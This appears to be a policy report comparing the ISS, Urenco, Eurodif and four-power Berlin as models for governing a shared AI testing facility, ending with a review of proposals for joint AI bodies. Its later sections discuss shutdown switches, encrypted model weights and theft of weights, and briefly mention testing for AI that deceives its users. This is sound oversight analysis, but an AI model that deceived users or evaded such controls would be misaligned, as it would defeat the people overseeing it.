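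Secrecy between modules is the hardest part of the station's arrangement for an AI testing facility to copy. Station partners normally freely share the data needed to connect modules and keep them safe, but they can restrict access to detailed designs. This works because a hatch or power socket reveals little about the laboratory behind it. A connection to an AI model reveals much more, because anyone who can send the model enough questions can look for its weaknesses or train another model on the answers. Testers who need to examine training data or checkpoints require even more access, equivalent to going inside the module.

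The station's crew also works as one team in all the modules, so the station protects secrets more by marking documents and encrypting data than by locking doors. A facility holding model weights would need locked doors too. The station's secrets are less sensitive than weights, but according to the 2009 lessons, American arms export rules still made it hard for every partner to get technical data from NASA's contractors, which caused delays and extra costs. The Intergovernmental Agreement allowed this because it does not require a partner to transfer data against its own national law. A testing facility that copied that clause would leave its partners exposed to another order like the one that barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026.

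Ownership by module would also let each party judge its own models. Station partners certify the safety of their own modules, and NASA certifies the whole station. The partners have a strong reason to be honest, since their own astronauts live there. A company that wants to release a model has less reason to be honest, so other parties should choose and score the tests.

The right to hold back would need a limit for the same reason. If an owner could refuse any test of its own model, the facility would test only what owners were willing to show. The founders could let an owner refuse a test on security grounds but require the facility to publish the refusal.

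The chair's power to make the final decision is easier to transfer to a testing facility. Someone there must be able to make urgent decisions, such as whether to halt a test after a suspected leak. The lead party could have the final say on security and scheduling but not on how a model is scored, which can be as political as the meaning of "peaceful purposes". The station does not offer a quick way to settle such disputes. Its partners could leave the meaning of "peaceful" vague for decades, but a government waiting to decide on a model's release needs a result.

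The station's timetable would be too slow for AI. Partners submit their research plans five years ahead, and Europe's laboratory reached orbit 20 years after the first agreement. A shared AI testing facility would need to reset partners' shares of testing time every year or so, and the connections between its modules would have to last through several generations of models.

Mutual dependence would be harder to create in a shared AI testing facility than on the space station, where nobody could quickly replace Russia's engines or America's solar panels. The United States could probably build its own version of Britain's Zero Energy test within months. Partners might become harder to replace if they held secure sites, scarce computing power or classified knowledge of threats.

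The founders should also agree on exit terms before any party becomes essential. A station partner can leave with one year's notice. Because the United States depended on Canada's robotic arm, Canada had to promise that if it left, it would hand over whatever the Americans needed to keep using the arm, in return for compensation. Russia has no comparable obligation under the agreement.

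## Urenco and Eurodif: sharing a plant without sharing its secrets

Each partner in the International Space Station owns its modules and can restrict access to their detailed designs. The European governments that enriched uranium together from the 1970s had a far more dangerous technology to protect. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium atoms that split easily, and the same equipment can produce the low proportion needed for power stations or the high proportion needed for nuclear weapons.

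Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their technology in a joint company, Urenco, and each government could veto the transfer of that technology to anyone else. France kept its technology to itself and let other countries buy shares in a French plant, Eurodif. Urenco's designs leaked to Pakistan. Eurodif's foreign partners never had access to its designs, and one of them, Iran, never received any uranium from the plant.

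### One vote each

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in the Dutch town of that name on 4 March 1970. Under its text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), each country may take an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee supervises them. Each government has one vote there, every decision must be unanimous, and the chair passes to another country each year. The committee decides on a fixed list of matters, which include:

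- security rules and the classification of secrets;
- any transfer of the technology, or export of equipment and materials, outside the three countries;
- the companies' founding documents and ownership, and changes to either;
- the sites of major plants;
- research that the governments pay for jointly.

The companies must carry out the committee's directives on these matters. Their boards run the ordinary business.

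Ministers used the committee to agree on conditions in advance. In 1978 a British MP asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, whether he would veto exports of enriched uranium to Brazil. Benn replied that no veto was needed because the three governments had already negotiated adequate conditions, according to Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament. By early 1979 the governments had also agreed to expand the Dutch and British plants and create a German company, according to Hansard (1979).

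Unanimity lets any member block a decision, but the treaty gives the others some ways around a refusal. If the partners will not pay for the capacity to fill an order from one country, that country can provide the missing money, and the companies must then fill the order. A government that wants a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies. If they don't accept within four months, the government can go ahead alone, but it must offer the companies the results before using them.

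A testing facility could copy this research rule, letting a partner whose proposed test the board rejected run the test itself and then offer the results to everyone. Four months would be too long to wait, since AISI built Zero Energy in only five months.

The treaty's arbitration clause is much weaker. A government can take a dispute to arbitration only if no other government objects on security grounds, and in a partnership built around a secret, almost any serious dispute could prompt such an objection. The withdrawal rule is better. Any member can leave after ten years with one year's notice, but its secrecy duties remain in force until the governments agree on a replacement.

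### Owners who cannot see the designs

According to Urenco, the British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, share the rest. The German government therefore votes on the Joint Committee without owning any shares, and the two energy companies have no vote there.

France joined part of the arrangement in 2005 through the Treaty of Cardiff. The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), covers the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Urenco owned half of ETC, and the French state-controlled company Areva owned the other half. A committee of the four governments supervises ETC, again by unanimous vote.

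The governments must ensure that owning shares in ETC does not give anyone access to its secrets. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see them. The treaty instead protects the owners' entitlement to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and ETC may not favour one customer or plant over another within the four countries. These protections matter to both Urenco and Areva because they compete to sell enrichment.

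The United States got a plant on more restrictive terms. A 1992 agreement set the conditions for bringing the European technology to a Urenco plant at Eunice, New Mexico (Congressional Research Service, 2014), which is the country's only commercial enrichment plant, according to Power Magazine. A further agreement, in the UK government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), covers any later American plants that use ETC's machines. The United States may use the technology only for peaceful purposes. It may send technology from France only to France, and technology from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands only to those three countries.

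The secrecy was never complete, because American regulators could not license a plant without knowing how it worked. Under the later agreement, secret documents go first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Individuals can see them if they have clearance from their own government and approval from the commission or its European counterpart.

The later agreement also gives the United States, as host, some control over the other parties. Data from the plant can be classified under American law, and the European governments and companies then need to follow an agreed procedure to see data from their own machines. A testing facility in the United States could have the same problem if the government classified its results. The founders should agree beforehand that partners can see the results of any test they helped to run.

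### A translator at Almelo

In 1972 the Dutch company FDO, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. He stayed about three years and worked briefly as a translator at the Almelo plant, where a British minister told Parliament he may well have been able to see confidential information (Hansard, 1979). An FDO photographer told Dutch investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Khan returned to Pakistan that year. Dutch officials concluded in 1979 that he had obtained parts of an advanced design known as 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on nuclear energy.

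The partners had a rule that should have kept Khan out, since only the Joint Committee could let citizens of a fourth country see secret information. Nobody asked the committee about him or told it when he left. The treaty required the Dutch to report the apparent breach, but they did so only long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press. By then, at its usual rate of about four meetings a year, the committee would have met around a dozen times since Khan left.

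The Labour MP Tam Dalyell argued that the silence had lost the partners a chance to slow Pakistan down. Pakistan had little industry and needed to buy parts abroad, and Dalyell thought Khan's most important gain was possibly learning where to buy them. In November 1978, Britain put export controls on one such part, a device that changes the frequency of an electricity supply. The Dutch gave the committee their first findings seven months later. Dalyell's argument is plausible, though nobody can know how much sooner Britain would have acted.

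In September 1979 the committee found its security rules adequate in principle and agreed to closer monitoring, with regular reports from each country's security authorities, according to Hansard (1979). That verdict was too generous, because the rule on foreign staff, though sensible, worked only if the employer asked for permission and the host government checked that it had. The Dutch also investigated their own failure, but their public report left out the 4M design. The full version, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979), came out only in December 2005.

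Like Khan, Iraqi agents stole centrifuge technology in this period, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The 2005 treaty requires each country to tell the others promptly of any actual or reasonably suspected leak and to report what its investigation finds. But only the country where the leak happened can prosecute.

A testing facility would need to apply its access rules to contractors and support staff as strictly as to its own testers, because people with a small role in the decisions can still have a great deal of access. Translators, for example, have to read what they translate. In the joint tests by AI institutes, translation was a main task of Canada and Kenya, the two members with no record of running a model.

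The facility could also keep one access list that every partner can inspect, and its computer could block anyone who isn't on it. Urenco's partners, by contrast, had to trust a Dutch employer to ask before giving someone access. Staff who raise concerns also need protection. The FDO photographer who had raised concerns later lost his job, and the Dutch authority for whistleblowers found that his employer had not given the real reason.

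Urenco's nationality rule is a better example to follow than the American directive of June 2026, which barred every foreigner from two of Anthropic's models, because Urenco's rule treated the citizens of all three partner countries alike. Nationality is still a crude test, because a Dutch, German or British employee could have copied the same drawings.

### Britain's request of 2026

Urenco must now apply its voting rules to a dispute that its founders did not clearly settle. The UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) reported that Britain was exploring ways to produce its own reactor fuel for defence. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help produce this fuel, which would power submarines. British submarine reactors use uranium enriched enough for weapons.

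In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, the Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament that when Urenco was founded, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the company is obliged to cooperate. In *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials could not establish whether this reservation was written down, but it agrees that the treaty leaves room for Urenco to support the program. The treaty stops the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine fuel. It also forbids members to exploit the technology commercially outside the partnership, but has no such ban on military use.

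German politicians have argued that the unanimity rule gives Berlin a veto, according to *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco*, an article in the German newspaper taz. The panel's reading makes that doubtful, because the committees have no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member. But the panel may concede too much to Britain, because both treaties also forbid a government to use information transferred to it for anything but the joint work, unless the partners agree otherwise. That restriction could cover know-how, though it would be harder to apply to finished machines.

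The panel thinks the partners could block the supply of machines through the shareholders' votes in ETC, although it expects them to approve the supply. Germany would find this hardest because its government owns no shares and would have to persuade RWE and E.ON to vote its way.

The partners can veto sending the technology to outsiders but have no clear veto over what one of them does with it at home. This gap would matter in a testing facility because hacking tasks that measure a model's skill could also help a government train a model for attacks. The founders should therefore make any use of shared tests outside the facility a reserved matter.

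### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973. Sweden withdrew the next year, and its 10% share passed to Iran in 1975. Iran held the share indirectly, by owning 40% of Sofidif, a joint company with France that owned 25% of Eurodif.

France owned the other 60% of Sofidif, as well as 28% of Eurodif in its own name, according to an old report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. If votes followed shares and France directed all of Sofidif's votes, Iran's tenth would have counted for France:

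| Country | Share of ownership | Share of votes, if France directed Sofidif |
|---|---|---|
| France | 43% | 53% |
| Italy | 25% | 25% |
| Belgium | 11% | 11% |
| Spain | 11% | 11% |
| Iran | 10% | 0% |

France had more control than its votes gave it. The plant was on French soil and under French law alone, and no treaty committee supervised it. Only France had access to the technology, so its partners lacked the information to judge decisions such as investments in new equipment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

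Iran's claim to uranium came from a separate deal. In 1974 the Shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to help build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

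The two sides spent the next 12 years arguing about money. Iran wanted its loan back with interest. French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled contracts and tried to seize the loan repayments. The law report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) covers this dispute.

A settlement was almost ready in July 1991 when Iran's foreign minister reportedly asked for enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power. France refused, saying the old contract had expired in 1990. The settlement at the end of 1991 gave Iran $1.6 billion and compensated the French companies, partly through an export insurer.

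Iran kept its shares, but the 1991 agreements gave it no access to the technology and no right to take uranium, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007). The shares paid dividends until France blocked the payments under United Nations sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. An Areva spokeswoman said in Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009) that Iran had never received a single gram of enriched uranium from France.

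Both sides share the blame. Iran broke the contract first, and France would have taken a real risk by supplying it in 1991. But Iran later cited Eurodif as proof that it could not rely on foreign suppliers and had to enrich uranium itself. *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* suggested that the memory of Eurodif made Iran reluctant to accept Russia's proposal for a joint enrichment plant on Russian soil. Iran built its own centrifuge plants, which American and Israeli forces attacked in March 2026.

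### What a stake should buy

Eurodif worked for the countries that stayed on good terms with France. It supplied partners that, like Iran, had no access to the technology, and it went on to sell fuel to almost 100 reactors worldwide. But shares alone gave no right to uranium, so Iran's stake could not replace its purchase contract once that had ended.

A testing facility's founding agreement should therefore specify each partner's testing time, as the space station's partners did with laboratory space and astronauts' time. ETC's treaty does something similar for the supply of centrifuges. The lead party will want a way to suspend a partner that becomes hostile, as Iran's case shows. The agreement could name the grounds for suspension, let other partners vote on it, and set the refund in advance. Iran eventually got its money back with interest, but a refund can't give a government another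 chance to test a model before its release.

France's secrecy had the advantage that partners who never worked in the plant had little opportunity to steal its technology. It also kept them from learning to run a plant, so after 25 years they were no closer to replacing France than at the start.

France's lead did not last either. By 2005 Areva wanted to replace Eurodif's plant as soon as possible, and it turned to the centrifuges that Urenco's partners had developed together. To get them, Areva had to buy half of the company that made them, on terms that gave it no right to see the designs.

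That change took about three decades, but a similar change in AI testing could take months. If the lead party kept its partners away from its methods, they would soon be unable to run the current tests or judge whether the facility should replace them. Partners could learn most of these skills by designing, running and scoring tests, without access to the model weights.

### Centrifuge designs and model weights

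A thief can copy a centrifuge design, much like model weights, without the owner noticing, and nobody can undo the theft. The Khan case is therefore good evidence about how an insider gets access and how slowly partners may learn of the theft.

The Khan case is weaker evidence about what happens after a theft. Pakistan still had to find parts, materials and engineers to use the stolen designs, and governments could restrict the parts even after Khan had left. Model weights are a finished product, which a thief could run on rented powerful computers without building a factory. Export controls on chips might slow a thief who wanted to run a stolen model on a large scale, but they would not give governments years to respond, as they had with Pakistan.

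Stolen model weights lose some of their value faster than a stolen centrifuge design, because newer models soon overtake them. But a model that can break into computer networks remains useful to an attacker until the networks' owners fix the weaknesses it can find.

Urenco's practice of sharing centrifuges but not their designs could work better for AI than for uranium. People can learn a centrifuge's design by examining it, which is why the Cardiff treaty also classifies secret information built into equipment. But testers can query an AI model remotely without seeing its weights, and some proposals for joint AI bodies would rely on such tests.

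An AI testing facility cannot as easily share its findings while keeping its methods secret. A power company can measure the uranium it buys without seeing the centrifuges, but a government cannot judge a finding about an AI model without knowing how the facility ran the test. A lead party could therefore reasonably withhold the model's weights from its partners, but not the test methods.

Uranium plants also have outside inspectors. The Treaty of Almelo relied on European and international nuclear agencies, as well as national authorities, to check that nobody diverted uranium to weapons. Those inspectors counted material but did not check who read the drawings, which is where Urenco's security failed. An outside auditor at a testing facility should check the access records as well as the test results and report to every partner at the same time.

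## Four-power rule in Berlin after 1945

Urenco's three governments have worked under a unanimity rule for half a century. After the Second World War, four governments that trusted each other far less used the same rule to run occupied Germany, and their joint government broke down within three years. Two smaller bodies that the same four powers ran in Berlin, an air traffic centre and a prison, kept working for about 40 years longer.

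### Four vetoes and no way around them

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in London in November 1944, while Germany was still fighting, on how they would govern it. France joined the agreement the following year. CVCE's *Agreement between the Allies on Control Machinery in Germany* (1944) gave each power's commander-in-chief supreme authority in his own zone of Germany. Together the commanders formed the Allied Control Council, which decided the main questions "affecting Germany as a whole". The Council had to meet at least once every ten days, its members took turns as chair, and every decision had to be unanimous.

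Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone. The powers divided the city into sectors and created a second body under the Council, the Kommandatura, to run it. Each power had one commandant there. The chair rotated every two weeks at first and later every month, and the Soviet commandant won the first turn by coin toss.

The chair could open and close meetings but, unlike the NASA chair of the space station's coordination board, could not settle disagreements. The 1944 agreement had no arbitration clause and no time limit after which a majority vote would be enough. Commandants who disagreed could refer a question to the Control Council, but the same four governments could also veto decisions there.

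In July 1945 an American officer, Colonel Frank Howley, drafted rules that would have let the powers govern separately whenever they could not agree. Washington insisted on unanimity in every case, so his superiors dropped the idea. By the end of 1948 the powers were governing Berlin separately anyway, but without agreed rules for doing so.

### The advantage of arriving first

Soviet troops captured Berlin in early May 1945 and held the whole city for about two months before the Western forces took over their sectors. In that time they appointed officials, issued regulations and removed much of the industrial equipment from the western districts. The Kommandatura's first order, on 11 July, kept all Soviet regulations in force until further notice. After that, the Western powers needed Soviet consent to change any of them.

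Howley, who became the American commandant, wrote in 1950 that Soviet officers answered Western protests by citing some regulation from before the Western powers arrived. He was a fierce critic of the Soviet Union, but the wording of the first order supports his account. The police president, Paul Markgraf, was also a Soviet choice. In May 1948, according to the Otago Daily Times' *RUSSIANS LEAVE FOUR-POWER MEETING IN BERLIN* (1948), the Soviet delegation walked out of the committee shouting when the British questioned his appointment.

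Equal vetoes therefore favoured the party that had made the rules before the others arrived. The same could happen in a testing facility if the lead party wrote the scoring methods and then gave every member a veto over changes. The founders could avoid this by letting the lead party's original rules expire after a few months unless the partners voted to keep them.

### What the Kommandatura achieved

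The four powers governed Berlin together for a while. The American military government counted more than 1,200 agreements in the Kommandatura, more than one for every day between its first meeting and the Soviet walkout. The powers held city-wide elections, gave Berlin a constitution, reformed its schools and removed Nazis from public posts. Deputies and committees settled most questions and passed only the hardest ones to the commandants.

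Even small matters could be hard to settle. Howley recalled that the commandants could not agree on how to control potato bugs because the Soviet side had made the bugs a political issue.

### The breakdown of 1948

The Control Council had been in trouble for longer. In late 1945 Time reported a growing feeling in Washington and London that it would not work. In December 1947 the four foreign ministers failed to agree on Germany's future. Two months later the Western powers met in London with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to discuss a government for western Germany, without inviting the Soviet Union.

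Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the Soviet commander, chaired the Council in March and called a meeting for the 20th. He demanded to know what the London conference had decided and what orders his colleagues had received. The Western members answered that the conference had only made recommendations and that they would tell him when they had orders. The British member complained that the Soviet side had not reported its own unilateral actions either. Sokolovsky then read a prepared statement that the Council no longer existed as an organ of government, declared the meeting over and left with his whole delegation. Murphy (1948) gives the American account in *740.00119 Control (Germany)/3–2048*.

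Sokolovsky (1948), in *Statement by Vassili Sokolovsky*, argued that only the four powers together could decide the matters the three Western powers had discussed in London. His argument had merit, since a new state in western Germany would affect Germany as a whole. The Western commanders could reply that each of them was supreme in his own zone. The 1944 agreement supported both positions, and it gave nobody the power to decide which questions required a joint decision.

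The Kommandatura lasted three months longer. By June its members were arguing about several things that none of them could decide:

- The Soviet authorities required people to hand in parcels for the western zones at post offices in the Soviet sector. The rule had held up 116 truckloads for nearly three months. The Soviet delegate defended it on the ground that the parcels had to cross the Soviet zone.
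- The British accused the Soviet side of restricting transport to keep Berlin's goods for sale in the Soviet zone.
- The Soviet commandant, General Kotikov, wanted the Kommandatura to adopt 14 points on workers' pay and conditions as a single package. After eight months of debate, the Soviet administration had made all 14 law in its own sector by an edict called Order No. 20.

On 16 June the French chairman, General Ganeval, asked the Soviet delegation to withdraw the order so that the four could discuss the points one by one. The meeting had run for more than 13 hours when Howley, with the chairman's permission, went home and left his deputy in charge. The Soviet delegate called this an insult, demanded an apology and walked out.

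Papers Past's *ALLIED KOMMANDATURA STILL WORKING* shows how quickly accounts of the break diverged. The Soviet newspaper in Germany blamed Howley for going to bed when a Soviet proposal came up. A German news agency reported that the Soviet delegation left when Ganeval suggested dropping the 14 points because it was late. Soviet officials still attended three committee meetings the next morning, so the break may not yet have been final.

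Two days after the walkout, the Western powers announced a new currency for their zones. The Soviet Union cut the land routes to western Berlin on 24 June, and American and British aircraft began supplying more than two million people there. On 1 July the Soviet chief of staff in the city told his Western colleagues that the Kommandatura no longer existed, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *RUSSIANS END FOUR-POWER RULE IN BERLIN*. A month later the Soviet staff took down their flag and removed their files.

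The city's own government split that winter. The Communists set up a separate administration in the east five days before elections in the western sectors. According to a radio report in Downs's *1948. The Allied Kommandatura on the Future of Germany* (2017), Western observers thought this was a mistake because the Communists could have blamed the West for dividing the city if they had waited a little longer.

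On 21 December the three Western commandants met in the Kommandatura building and resumed work. According to a Reuter report in Papers Past, Ganeval argued that the Soviet Union could not abolish the body by leaving, because only all four governments together could change the agreement that had created it. The same argument implied that three commandants could not act for all four. The three went ahead because they refused to let the Soviet absence obstruct the city's administration, and they accepted that their orders would apply only in their own sectors.

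### How the Western powers changed the rules

In May 1949, two days after the blockade ended, the Western commandants gave western Berlin a new statute. Previously, city officials had needed advance approval from all four powers for anything they did, so any one power could block them. Under the statute, the city could act unless the occupying powers overruled it on security grounds. The British commandant said the Soviet Union would have to accept this change if it wanted to return, according to Downs's *1949. Western Occupation Powers Grant Greater Autonomy to West Berlin* (2017).

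The three commandants also gained a higher body that could settle their disagreements. When they could not agree on a new city constitution in 1950, they sent it to the Allied High Commission, which supervised West Germany. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the commission approved the text on 23 August with some articles suspended. The city assembly had adopted it 19 days earlier. The commission and the commandants represented the same three governments, so a second look at a higher level can help when the members are allies. The Control Council had offered the same kind of appeal to four rivals, with much less success.

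### The air traffic centre and the prison

The Control Council agreed in November 1945 on air corridors between Berlin and the western zones. A British minister told Parliament in 1948 that the agreement merely established the corridors, and neither gave the Soviet government particular rights nor limited it (Hansard, 1948). In November 1946 the Americans proposed free flight over all of Germany, but the Soviet side refused, saying the corridors were adequate, and the agreement stayed as it was (State Department, *740.00119 Control (Germany)/11–2146*, 1946).

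The Berlin Air Safety Centre began managing this traffic in February 1946. Officers of all four powers worked in one building around the clock, and the Western controllers told their Soviet colleague about each flight. When an airline from any other country asked to use a corridor, Soviet officials could stamp the request with one of three answers: permission granted with safety guaranteed, permission granted with safety not guaranteed, or permission denied. The second stamp let them record an objection without stopping the aircraft.

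The centre stayed open through the blockade, though some of the controllers came to blows during it. It did not prevent harassment. In 1961 a Soviet fighter armed with rockets flew 200 feet from the wingtip of a Pan American airliner inside a corridor, according to Time's *The Troubled Sky*. Many Western officers then expected the Soviet Union to leave the centre eventually, but it stayed until the centre closed at the end of 1990, after German reunification.

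Spandau prison, in the British sector, held seven Nazi leaders convicted at Nuremberg. Each of the four powers had a director there, and their soldiers took turns guarding it for a month at a time. Soviet troops therefore came into West Berlin for three months of every year. From 1966 the only prisoner was Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy. The Western governments were willing to release him, but the Soviet Union refused, so the prison stayed open until he died in August 1987.

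### Why these two lasted

The four powers had already made the important decisions about the corridors and the prisoners, so the staff of both bodies only had to carry them out. Both bodies also had narrow tasks and written procedures, but narrowness alone does not explain why they differed from the Kommandatura, since the parcels dispute was narrow too. When the powers disagreed about Hess, the existing arrangement continued. In the Kommandatura, a disagreement meant that the city could not act, so a power that wanted something done had a reason to do it alone.

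Shared danger probably helped the air centre survive, since a collision could have killed people from either side or started a fight that neither wanted. It cannot explain why joint control of Spandau prison lasted, since the only prisoner was an old man who threatened nobody. Each side also gained something by staying. Soviet officers learned about Western flights over their zone, and Time observed that their work at the centre tacitly recognised the West's right to make those flights. The prison gave Soviet soldiers a regular place in West Berlin. Two surviving bodies are few to generalise from, especially as the Kommandatura's technical committees did not survive.

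### Rivalry or the voting rule

The simplest explanation for the collapse of four-power rule in 1948 is that the Soviet Union and the West wanted different things for Germany, and no voting rule could have reconciled them. The State Department's *Coverage and Organization of the Volume* attributes the collapse to Soviet intransigence, while Sokolovsky blamed the West. Both were involved in the dispute, but neither blamed the unanimity rule.

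Much of the evidence supports the view that the unanimity rule did not cause the breakdown. Sokolovsky's statement was typed before the meeting began, according to Time. Three days earlier, officials had found no regular business for the Council to discuss, so a final blocked vote was hardly the cause. The Kommandatura had also reached its 1,200 agreements under the same rule. Majority voting would probably have ended the partnership sooner, because the Soviet Union would have lost the important votes by three to one and, with an army in its own zone, could have ignored the results.

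Austria is the best evidence that the rule also mattered. The same four powers occupied it and supervised its government through a similar council. In June 1946 they agreed that most Austrian laws would take effect after 31 days unless the council objected. An objection needed all four votes, so one power could no longer block an ordinary law by itself. The council kept meeting through the Berlin blockade and until the occupation ended in 1955. The comparison is imperfect, because Austria already had a single elected government and mattered less to both sides than Germany did.

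The rivalry was therefore the main cause, but the unanimity rule made it more damaging. Every refusal stopped joint work, and every unilateral act, such as Order No. 20 or the new currency, gave the other side a new grievance. A rule that let the city act while the powers disagreed might not have saved the Control Council, but it could have preserved more of Berlin's joint administration.

### Vetoes and routines in a testing facility

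Some current proposals for joint AI bodies also include vetoes. In a testing facility, a veto would do the most harm if it covered the publication of results, since any government could then suppress a bad finding about its own country's model. The middle stamp at the air centre suggests a better rule, under which the facility would publish every result on schedule and a partner could declare that it does not vouch for a result. Outsiders would see the disagreement and could judge the partner's reasons.

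The four powers also reported on their own zones, and each side accused the other of hiding what it did there. Companies and governments that test their own models would face the same suspicion. If they had to report at fixed intervals and admit inspectors from the other parties, the parties could at least argue about the findings instead of a refusal to answer.

The air centre is a better precedent for routines that change slowly, such as access logs and alerts about suspected theft of model weights, than for the tests, which it fits poorly because they would change far faster than its corridors did. Stolen weights could threaten every party, much as a mid-air collision did. A small office with staff from all parties could run the slower routines under written rules and keep working while the board argued about how to score a model.

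A testing facility could not adopt Spandau Prison's monthly rotation unchanged. It was safe to let a rival guard Hess for a month, but a rival in charge of the computers for a month would have time to copy the model weights. Partners could instead take turns running and scoring the tests while custody of the weights stayed in one place. This would also give each partner regular practice at running and scoring tests. The Kommandatura's rotating chair could not provide such practice because the chair only managed the meetings.

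The founders should also decide in advance what happens when a member walks out. The Western commandants took six months to resume their meetings, and then had to improvise a legal argument for meeting as three. A testing facility could lose track of several new models in that time. Its agreement could let the remaining members continue after a week or two, require members to keep copies of all test records in more than one country, and let the absent member return under the rules in force at that time.

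## Proposals for jointly run AI bodies

Researchers have published designs for AI bodies that several parties would run together. Most of these bodies would not test models, but their designers had to decide who would sit on the board, how it would vote, where the machines would be located and who could block a decision. The founders of a testing facility would face the same choices.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators. It is the only one of the main designs whose purpose is testing. The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favours having governments build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI".

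*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people until it is safe to do so. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers such AI an extinction risk. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack (Oxford University), Trager and colleagues, describes a data centre where rival governments could check that each was keeping an agreement.

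Governments would run three of these bodies:

| Design | Purpose | Who governs | Where the machines stand | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Building AI | Nine founding countries at first, with 52% for the United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | On major decisions, the United States or any four founders |
| Draft treaty | Enforcing limits on AI | The United States and China at first | Declared sites in each member country | The United States or China |
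| Mutually verified data centre | Checking that states keep agreements | The parties to the agreement, jointly | A neutral country | Either side |

### Developers and evaluators in one consortium

Outside testing was still new when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote. They listed six organisations known in September 2023 to test for large-scale risks, and four had no publicly known partner. The evaluators that worked with leading developers seemed to concentrate on extreme risks, such as AI that deceives its users or helps make biological weapons. They neglected other widespread harms, such as damage to economies.

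The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them, accredit evaluators and produce standards. It would also reduce negotiation. If five developers, six evaluators and ten regulators each had to deal with every party outside their own group, there would be 5 × 6 + 5 × 10 + 6 × 10 = 140 relationships. With a consortium in the middle, there would be 21, one for each party. That position would give the consortium's staff some of the influence that NASA has at the centre of the space station partnership, so who employs them would matter a great deal.

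Evaluators who compete for a developer's business have a reason to go easy on its models, and accreditation could stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. But the developers would belong to the body that accredits their evaluators. They need to be members because they have the models, but the founders could exclude them from decisions about which evaluators to accredit.

Companies have found even limited cooperation on testing hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. An agreement to test unreleased models would probably be harder to reach, because a company can already buy access to its rival's public ones.

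### Intelsat for AGI

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which MacAskill means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who now do it, including experts. The member countries would stop training frontier models separately and pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, to develop AI for all of them. The United States would start with a majority, as it did in the early Intelsat, because MacAskill doubts that it would join on other terms. He described the proposal as a work in progress and had no plans to take it further.

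The United States would buy 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would buy 15% between them. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would qualify as founders because they already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, whether or not they joined. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Governments would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes. Only governments with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board.

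The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or putting a model into use, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The two-thirds voting requirement may protect the partners less than it seems to. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, just above the 66.7% they need. But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could meet the requirement alone. A treaty would have to specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total.

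Counting founders gives much better protection. Six of the nine would have to agree, so the United States would need five others to agree, however little they had invested. If the eight divided their 15% equally, each would have about 1.9% and a seat on the board. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2% and miss the threshold for a seat, but its agreement would still count as much as Germany's in the headcount on major decisions.

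MacAskill added safeguards beyond voting because he worried that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the machines down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds agreed.

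These measures would matter in a cut-off like the one Washington imposed in June 2026. A partner with a switch could not restore its own access, but it could stop the host from carrying on alone. The encryption is a weaker safeguard because a machine has to decrypt a model to run it, which leaves the weights less protected in use than in storage.

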